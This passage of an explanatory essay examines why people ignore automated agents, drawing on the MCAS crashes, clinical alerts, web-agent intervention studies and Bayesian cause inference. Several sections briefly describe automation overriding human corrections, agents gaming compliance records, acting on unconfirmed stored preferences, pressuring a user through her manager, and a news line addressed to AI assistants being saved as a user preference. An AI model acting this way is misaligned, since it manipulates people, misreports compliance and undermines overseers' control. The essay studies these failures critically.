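| They would immediately trim to remove the extra force on the column | The Lion Air crew did so repeatedly, but MCAS kept restarting; the Ethiopian Airlines captain only partly countered the first movement |
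| They would follow the memorised procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim | The crew of flight 610 did not; the other two crews did, but only after repeated movements |

Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of that failure, which the real crews faced all at once: disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings, and the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

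More warnings had not helped them understand the aircraft, and they lacked the one that would have pointed to the cause. According to the FAA, a message that the two angle sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

The NTSB's chairman said that crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* notes that he also stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The report is therefore stronger evidence against those assumptions than for or against any one pilot.

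Soon after the Lion Air crash, the retired investigator Roger Cox asked in Fortune (2018) why the crew that flew the same aircraft the day before could cope with the same fault and the next crew could not. The earlier captain had switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, seen the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could handle it.

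One success and one failure are weak evidence for that. The earlier crew also had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who told the captain that the aircraft was diving while the captain was reaching for a checklist.

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It meant this as an interim measure and also told Boeing to address the software. Four months later, before the new software was in service, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people.

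That crew did switch off the electric trim, but the nose was still trimmed too far down and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight recorder data suggest that they later switched the trim back on, perhaps because they needed it. They made two brief nose-up corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### What the redesign changed

The redesigned software treats a pilot's correction differently:

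| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensors** | Used one | Uses both, and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| **After the pilot trims** | Could make a full new movement | Can make only what remains of the first movement |
| **Number of activations** | Could repeat while the sensor reading stayed high | One until the angle has fallen again |
| **When the angle falls** | Returned the stabiliser to its original position | Takes account of the pilot's trim when returning it |
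| **Total movement** | Could build up until the column could not counter it | Stops while the column can still control the aircraft |

Suppose MCAS has moved the stabiliser 1.5 degrees out of a permitted 2.5 when the pilot trims against it. After the pilot released the switch, the old software could add another 2.5 degrees, while the new software can add at most 1 degree.

The redesigned MCAS still has no information about why the pilot trimmed. Boeing instead limited the damage that a wrong interpretation could do. The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. This is the opposite of relying on a better-trained pilot, although the return to service also required extra training.

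In addition to the software problem, a repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and nobody noticed before the flight. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in all.

### When repetition adds work

If a system takes silence for reluctance, it may repeat itself or turn up the volume. This gives people something else to deal with while they are still busy with whatever stopped them from responding. One of the pilot complaints that Woods and Sarter list is "Stop interrupting me while I am busy."

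The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts in an emergency can overload people and narrow their attention, so they may respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. It compares the MAX accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed probes.

A warning can also continue after it stops being useful. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the stick shaker ran for about 96 minutes, long after the captain had worked out that his instruments were wrong. He said the noise made communication difficult.

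Most of this evidence concerns many alerts at once or a single alert that never stops. It does not directly show what happens when an agent repeats an ignored instruction more loudly, though the extra work is likely to be similar.

Repetition helped some Cargo players. The Instructor's message played in a loop, so a player could listen once, walk back to her team and relay it as it played again. Looping also let the player who could not make out "Photographique" hand the phone to a friend. Repeating a message is useful to someone who has not heard it, especially if she can hang up once she has, but it gives no new information to someone who heard it and had a reason to do something else.

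### How penalties hide departures

The players who stopped swiping their cards show how even a mild penalty can distort a record. Suppose 100 players receive a recommendation. Sixty check in at the right station and 40 check in elsewhere, so the program records 60% as following it. After some rebukes, 15 of the 40 still go elsewhere but no longer swipe. The program now has 85 check-ins, 60 of them at the right station, so the recorded rate rises to 71% even though no more players are complying than before.

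Cargo shows that players used this tactic, but not how many did. Hospital software had a related problem, as the reasons doctors had to select for overriding alerts often did not match what they did next. Like punishment, requiring an explanation can encourage people to give a convenient answer instead of a true one.

People also fail to report important overrides for reasons other than fear of penalties. The captain who landed safely reported the disagreeing instruments to an engineer, but did not mention the stick shaker or say that he had switched off the electric trim. He thought the problems he had reported had caused the stick shaker. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. Removing penalties alone would therefore not produce a complete record.

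### What a learning system might conclude

Neither the Instructor nor MCAS learned from people's behaviour, so these cases cannot show how a learning system would respond, but their records show how one could go wrong. If the Instructor had adjusted its calls to raise the recorded rate from 60% to 71%, it would have "learned" that rebukes work and made more of them, which could have led more players to stop swiping.

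A log can also overstate how often people comply, as it did in the Seoul emergency department when doctors removed prescriptions and soon reordered them. A system trained on that log would learn to keep showing alerts that the doctors had overridden.

A system could sometimes learn a useful lesson from non-compliance without knowing the reasons for it. In the radioactive-cloud game, a planner that learned to leave pairs together would get more compliance. If changing partners takes longer than the planner allows for, its plans would also improve. But if players simply like their partners, the planner might choose a slower rescue to get more compliance. Compliance would rise in both cases, so the compliance rate alone wouldn't show whether the plans had improved.

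### When insisting on compliance is safer

An agent that backs down whenever people object can also be dangerous. The clearest example is TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. The few close encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski studied suggest that aircraft stay further apart when pilots follow its instructions, but not that pilots are more likely to follow them when TCAS insists. Still, treating every deviation from those instructions as a sign that the pilot knows best would be reckless.

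An automated agent with bad information becomes more dangerous as it becomes harder to overrule. There is good reason for TCAS to be persistent, because it has coordinated the escape with the other aircraft and the crew have only seconds to act. MCAS was also persistent, but it relied on one sensor, and the pilots did not know it existed.

The order issued after the Lion Air crash told pilots to leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. If the Ethiopian crew had done so, MCAS could not have made its final trim movement. But they would still have had to control an aircraft that was badly out of trim, and a firmer instruction would not have made that easier.

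A system also needs to strengthen its instructions early enough. At Überlingen, TCAS issued a stronger instruction to climb, but only eight seconds before the collision.

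## How an agent can work out why it was ignored

A program like the Instructor could learn more about why a player skipped a station from what she does next. If she checks in somewhere else with her team, she probably still wants credits, but if she stops answering her phone, she may have given up on the program. An agent can also learn from when people step in, and from whether they change their minds after it explains itself.

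### When people step in on web agents

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded when people took over from an agent and when they gave control back. They asked 20 people to do 20 web tasks each with CowPilot, a browser extension running on GPT-4o. Participants chose ten of the tasks themselves. The other ten were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for no more than $2,000. CowPilot highlighted each action before taking it, and participants could let it go ahead, pause it or take over.

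The 400 recordings make up a dataset called CowCorpus. On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 actions and the person 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. These figures imply about 500 human actions in all, but the paper gives a total of 1,476, so it is unclear how much people did by hand.

Guo and colleagues count each unbroken run of human actions as one intervention. The table gives their four measures, with an invented example in which a task takes ten actions and the person does the fourth, fifth and tenth:

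| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention frequency | Interventions ÷ all actions | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |
| Intervention intensity | Human actions ÷ agent actions | 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 |
| Position | Average position of the human actions, as a share of the task | 6.3 ÷ 10 = 0.63 |
| Handback rate | Interventions after which the agent acts again ÷ all interventions | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |

A low handback rate does not necessarily mean someone wanted to keep control. In the example, the tenth action finished the task, so there was nothing left to hand back.

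Participants often stepped in because the agent was stuck or had made a mistake, such as choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for a product. Others stepped in because of a preference the agent had ignored, such as a $100 limit on shoes, or one they hadn't thought about until the agent started choosing, such as a brand of toothpaste. People also took over to deal with things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and captchas, or to stop it before it made a mistake they could not undo.

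This list does not include confusion, although participants who could not understand what the agent was doing may have described the problem as an error. Defiance was unlikely to appear because participants were giving the agent tasks rather than taking instructions from it.

A clustering algorithm, set to find four groups, sorted the participants by the four measures:

| Style | How often they stepped in | When | What happened next |
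|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | They usually kept control |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | They sometimes handed back |
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | The agent finished most tasks alone |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They usually handed back |

With only 20 people, some of these groups must be very small, and another sample might divide differently. But the styles show why judging people by how often they step in can be misleading. A Takeover user and a Collaborative user may both intervene once in a task, but only the Collaborative user still wants the agent's help.

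### Predicting the next intervention

Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each agent action, whether the user would step in. The models received a screenshot, the page's structure, the proposed action and a history of the task. The researchers tested the models on 251 steps, and users had stepped in at 37 of them.

The best model, a trained version of Gemma 27B, was right 85.3% of the time, the same score a program would get by always predicting no intervention. The trained model was only slightly more useful than such a program. Its published error rates imply that it predicted an intervention at 16 steps, correctly in about eight cases, and missed 29 interventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training, caught 16 interventions but raised about 59 false alarms.

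Training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points (given as percentages in the paper), from a very low starting point. Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention at almost nine steps in ten and was right only 24% of the time.

The researchers tested the predictions with users by building them into PlowPilot, a new version of the extension that asked the user to step in only when an intervention seemed likely. Only four of the original 20 participants returned when invited, so the researchers added 12 new people. The 16 participants answered six questions about effort, control, preferences and speed, rating PlowPilot on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of CowPilot, and the paper describes this increase as a rise in usefulness. The average rating for whether the agent saved time, for example, rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

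The same agent carried out the tasks in both versions, so a better agent cannot explain the rise. However, most of the 16 participants had never used CowPilot, and the four who came back may have liked it more than those who did not. The trial also lacked a version that simply asked less often, which might have pleased people just as much.

### Knowing when but not why

Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that a user will take over from a shopping agent on a page of toothpaste listings. The user may want a particular brand, may have noticed that the agent is about to buy ten tubes, or may need to solve a captcha. The agent should ask about the brand in the first case, correct the quantity in the second and hand over the captcha in the third, but it can't tell from the 70% which case it is in.

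Programmers' messages to coding agents contain more clues. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections and reports that something still does not work, and treats abrupt interruptions separately. In one session, a user asked an agent to change a README file, which describes a project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, has similar categories.

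These labels describe only what the user did. A rejection could come from mistrust, a different goal or a bug. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports the reasons developers gave. The most common were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). Unlike in Cargo, where the players often misunderstood the program, here the agent had often misunderstood the person. A clearer explanation of the agent's plan would help a developer notice the misunderstanding, but the agent would still have to change the plan.

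### A worked example

An agent can combine clues like these using Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each possible cause, multiplies each one by how likely the person's behaviour would be if that were the cause, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The following example and all its numbers are invented. An irrigation agent in a greenhouse tells a grower to run the drip line on a bed of tomatoes for 20 minutes. She switches the agent off for that bed and waters it with a hose. The agent considers four causes:

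- **Not understood:** she does not see why the bed needs water from the drip line.
- **Unable:** the pump that supplies the bed has broken.
- **Goal conflict:** she also wants to wash insects off the leaves, which a drip line cannot do.
- **Defiance:** she thinks software has no business telling her what to do.

The agent then explains that the surface is damp but the soil around the roots is dry. She carries on with the hose.

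| Cause | Starting probability | Chance that she takes over but still waters the bed | Updated probability | Chance that she continues after the explanation | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not understood | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Unable | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Goal conflict | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| Defiance | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

For "not understood", the first update multiplies 0.4 by 0.6 to get 0.24. The four products add up to 0.38, so the updated probability is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63. The agent therefore has good reason to explain itself. When she continues despite the explanation, a goal conflict becomes the most likely cause, and a second explanation would probably waste her time.

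Explaining can therefore clear up a grower's confusion and also help the agent work out why she ignored it. If she had gone back to the drip line after the explanation, the probability that she had not understood would have risen to 0.88. A poor explanation makes this test less informative. Suppose 70% of confused growers would carry on by hand after reading it, instead of 20%. Her carrying on by hand would then lower the probability that she had not understood only from 0.63 to 0.60.

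The result also depends on the other guesses. Someone who objects to taking orders from software may still want her tomatoes watered. If the chance of that were 0.6 instead of 0.1, the final probability of defiance would be 0.26. In the original example, defiance and inability have the same likelihoods, so neither clue can separate them, and the agent would have to check the pump or ask her. The calculation also assumes a single cause, but she could be confused and also want to wash the leaves.

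Doctors in the trial of blood-pressure alerts behaved somewhat like the grower. They overrode most alerts, but according to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, they still ordered treatment in line with the advice more often than doctors who saw no alerts (49.9% against 34.6%). Some had apparently taken the advice but ordered the treatment in their own way. A system that recorded only clicks in the alert would not have detected this.

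*BASIS* (2026), a test of AI assistants, applies similar reasoning to users' mistaken beliefs. In one case, a programmer sees an error about a missing module and asks for a fix that will not work because the program is running in the wrong environment. The assistant has to infer the belief behind the request before it can help.

### Advice for people who follow only some of it

An agent can also adapt to non-compliance without knowing the reasons. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, assume that a system knows how often a person follows its advice and what they usually do otherwise. If *θ* is the share of advice the person follows, then:

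what the person does = *θ* × the recommended policy + (1 − *θ*) × their usual policy

The system chooses the recommendations that give the best results from this mixture. The aim is better results, not more compliance.

In one of their examples, which they suggest could describe a doctor, a new treatment is slightly better than the familiar one, but only if the doctor also follows the advice about the next step, because her usual next step would do harm. With one choice of numbers, the familiar treatment scores 0.50 and the new one scores 0.55 if she follows all the advice. If she follows each piece of advice half the time, her expected score falls to 0.275. The new treatment is worth recommending only if she follows more than 95% of the advice, so for most doctors the system should recommend the familiar one.

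Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also simulated a machine that gradually wears out, with an operator who never repairs it unless advised to. Advice designed for perfect compliance gave results up to 13.34% worse than advice that allowed for partial compliance. If the operator followed at least 88% of the advice, there was no difference. With an operator who already repaired the machine when it broke, the largest loss was about 4%.

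The basic version assumes that people are equally likely to follow advice in every situation, which was clearly not true of the players in the radioactive-cloud game. The method can use a different rate for each situation, but someone has to estimate those rates. The method can also miss the easiest solution. If a doctor ignores advice because the print is too small, the system may recommend a worse treatment instead of enlarging the print.

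Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study by Sun and colleagues in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software recommended box sizes without allowing for items that fold or squash. Sun's team changed the recommendations that packers were more than 50% likely to overrule. Non-compliance fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

Several later methods need less information at the start. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) presents a method that learns by trial and error, without a model of how the system's surroundings will respond. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, let the system advise only at critical moments. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, also use past responses to learn what people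 do when they ignore the system, instead of requiring this information in advance. They tested their method only on simulated drivers.

### Learning a goal from a correction

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats a correction as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee high above a table, and someone pushes the arm down. Many robots yield and then return to their planned path, so the person has to keep pushing, but the robot in this paper changes its plan.

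The robot scores each possible path by adding up features such as its length, its height above the table and its distance from the person, each multiplied by a weight. It has to estimate the weights that match the person's preferences from their pushes. When the person pushes the robot, it estimates which path they want and compares that path's features with those of the original. If the new path is lower, the robot gives more weight to staying near the table and plans the rest of the movement using the new weights.

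This assumes that the person has a fixed goal, that the robot already has the relevant features, and that the push was mostly intentional. If a person pushes the arm away because she does not understand where it is going, the robot will learn a preference she does not have. In terms of the greenhouse example, the robot assumes from the start that the cause is a goal conflict.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the learning robot and one that returned to its path. They needed less force and less time to correct the learning robot, and rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other. But they did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode", and pilots say much the same about their automation. The researchers had told participants which path to aim for, so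 the study did not test whether the robot could discover people's own preferences.

Pushes are often clumsy. Someone who presses the arm down may accidentally tilt the cup, and the robot may conclude that she wants it tilted. Losey and colleagues reduced this problem by changing only the weight of the feature that the push had affected most. In a simulation with a clumsy person, this cut the average number of corrections from 5.24 to 3.56. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, found that people conveyed their goals best when the robot considered their corrections together instead of separately.

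The timing of a correction can help too. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used Bayes' rule to estimate where people wanted a robot arm to put a block. The data included 3,585 corrections by 120 people. When a correction had just begun, its timing improved the estimate, except when the researchers included corrections from the very end of the movement. Once the person had let go, timing added nothing, because the arm was already close to where they wanted it. Timing is therefore most useful when the agent has little other information.

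### Matching the response to the cause

Once an agent has some idea of the cause, it can choose a suitable response:

| Likely cause | Response | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| She missed or misread the instruction | Resend or simplify it | Send "Bed 3: drip line, 20 minutes" |
| She does not see the reason | Explain | Say that the soil is dry around the roots |
| She cannot do it | Change the plan | Water from another pump and report the broken one |
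| She wants something else | Change the plan or offer a smaller role | Let her hose the leaves, then run the drip line for ten minutes |
| She rejects the agent's claim to direct her | Withdraw | Stop giving instructions but keep the soil readings available |

An agent can take a smaller role only if intermediate controls let people direct part of the task. Withdrawing does not settle a dispute about who has authority, so the greenhouse's owner should also hear about the dispute.

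When choosing a response, the agent should consider how much harm a mistake would do as well as which cause is most likely. If the agent is wrong, resending a message takes a few seconds of the grower's time, but withdrawing could leave her without help she still wants. So it makes sense to try the less harmful responses first, but not to keep repeating one that has failed.

Sometimes the agent itself needs correcting, and no explanation to its users would fix it. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that prompted emergency doctors to give a patient insulin. Doctors often overrode it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin", and researchers found that the alert was failing to detect some earlier doses. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes another alert, which appeared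 if doctors opened a list of medicines before pharmacists had finished checking it.

### The cost of asking

The simplest way to find out why someone ignored an agent is to ask, but asking interrupts them. The blood-pressure alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened a patient's chart, and stayed until the doctor accepted it, postponed it or gave a reason for overriding it. One doctor asked in the comment box for the removal of an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". Doctors could postpone the alert without giving a reason, and some did so at several visits in a row.

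Tesla's driver-assistance software has a similar prompt. Electrek reports that when a driver takes over, the prompt stays on the screen until the driver selects "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or records a voice note. WheelFront points out that this happens even if the driver takes over only to park closer to a charger. None of the four options fits a driver who did not understand what the car was doing, so the menu responses would tend to leave out a cause that better displays might fix.

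Forced answers are also often useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that users in two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. The most common reason, at 43.3%, was "physician approved override", which does not explain why the physician approved it. When users typed their own reasons, 68% of the entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

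Optional comments can be more informative, but someone has to read them. Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 comments on alerts in one year. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 and two physicians summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than the physicians' (an average of 3.4 out of 5 against 2.7) and similar in accuracy. Such summaries let a hospital find out why people ignore an alert without interrupting them again, but they cover only the people who chose to comment.

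### When inference goes wrong

An agent that infers reasons without asking can store a guess and keep acting on it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors. The user never agreed, but the assistant's memory recorded the suggestion as the user's preference, and all four tested agents later bought an audiobook on that basis without checking.

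*Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference for short answers can make models leave out information that people need for a decision. When a news article contained a line addressed to AI assistants, two of the models always saved it as the user's own preference. An agent that decides from one ignored message that someone dislikes detail could also be recording a preference the person doesn't have, and could leave out a warning months later because of it. Letting such guesses expire, or showing them to the user, would be safer.

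Records of when people ignore advice can also be sensitive. A driver's log might reveal that he brakes late or follows other cars too closely. Ma and colleagues protect such records by adding random noise to each action before the learning system receives it. Because the expected amount of noise is known, the system can correct for it on average. More noise improves privacy but makes it harder to find the best recommendation, and each additional query reveals a little more about the person.

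Knowing why people resist can also help an agent pressure them. Suppose the irrigation agent learns that the grower gives in whenever it mentions her manager. It could get more compliance by mentioning him every day, without improving its advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if a system always gives the best advice for the person's level of compliance, more compliance never makes the results worse. But the system measures those results by its own goal, so it has a reason to wear the grower down even if her goal is different.

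In an emergency, the agent may not have time to work out why it was ignored. As in the case of the forklift driver who does not stop, it should first make the situation safe if it can, and look for the reason afterwards.
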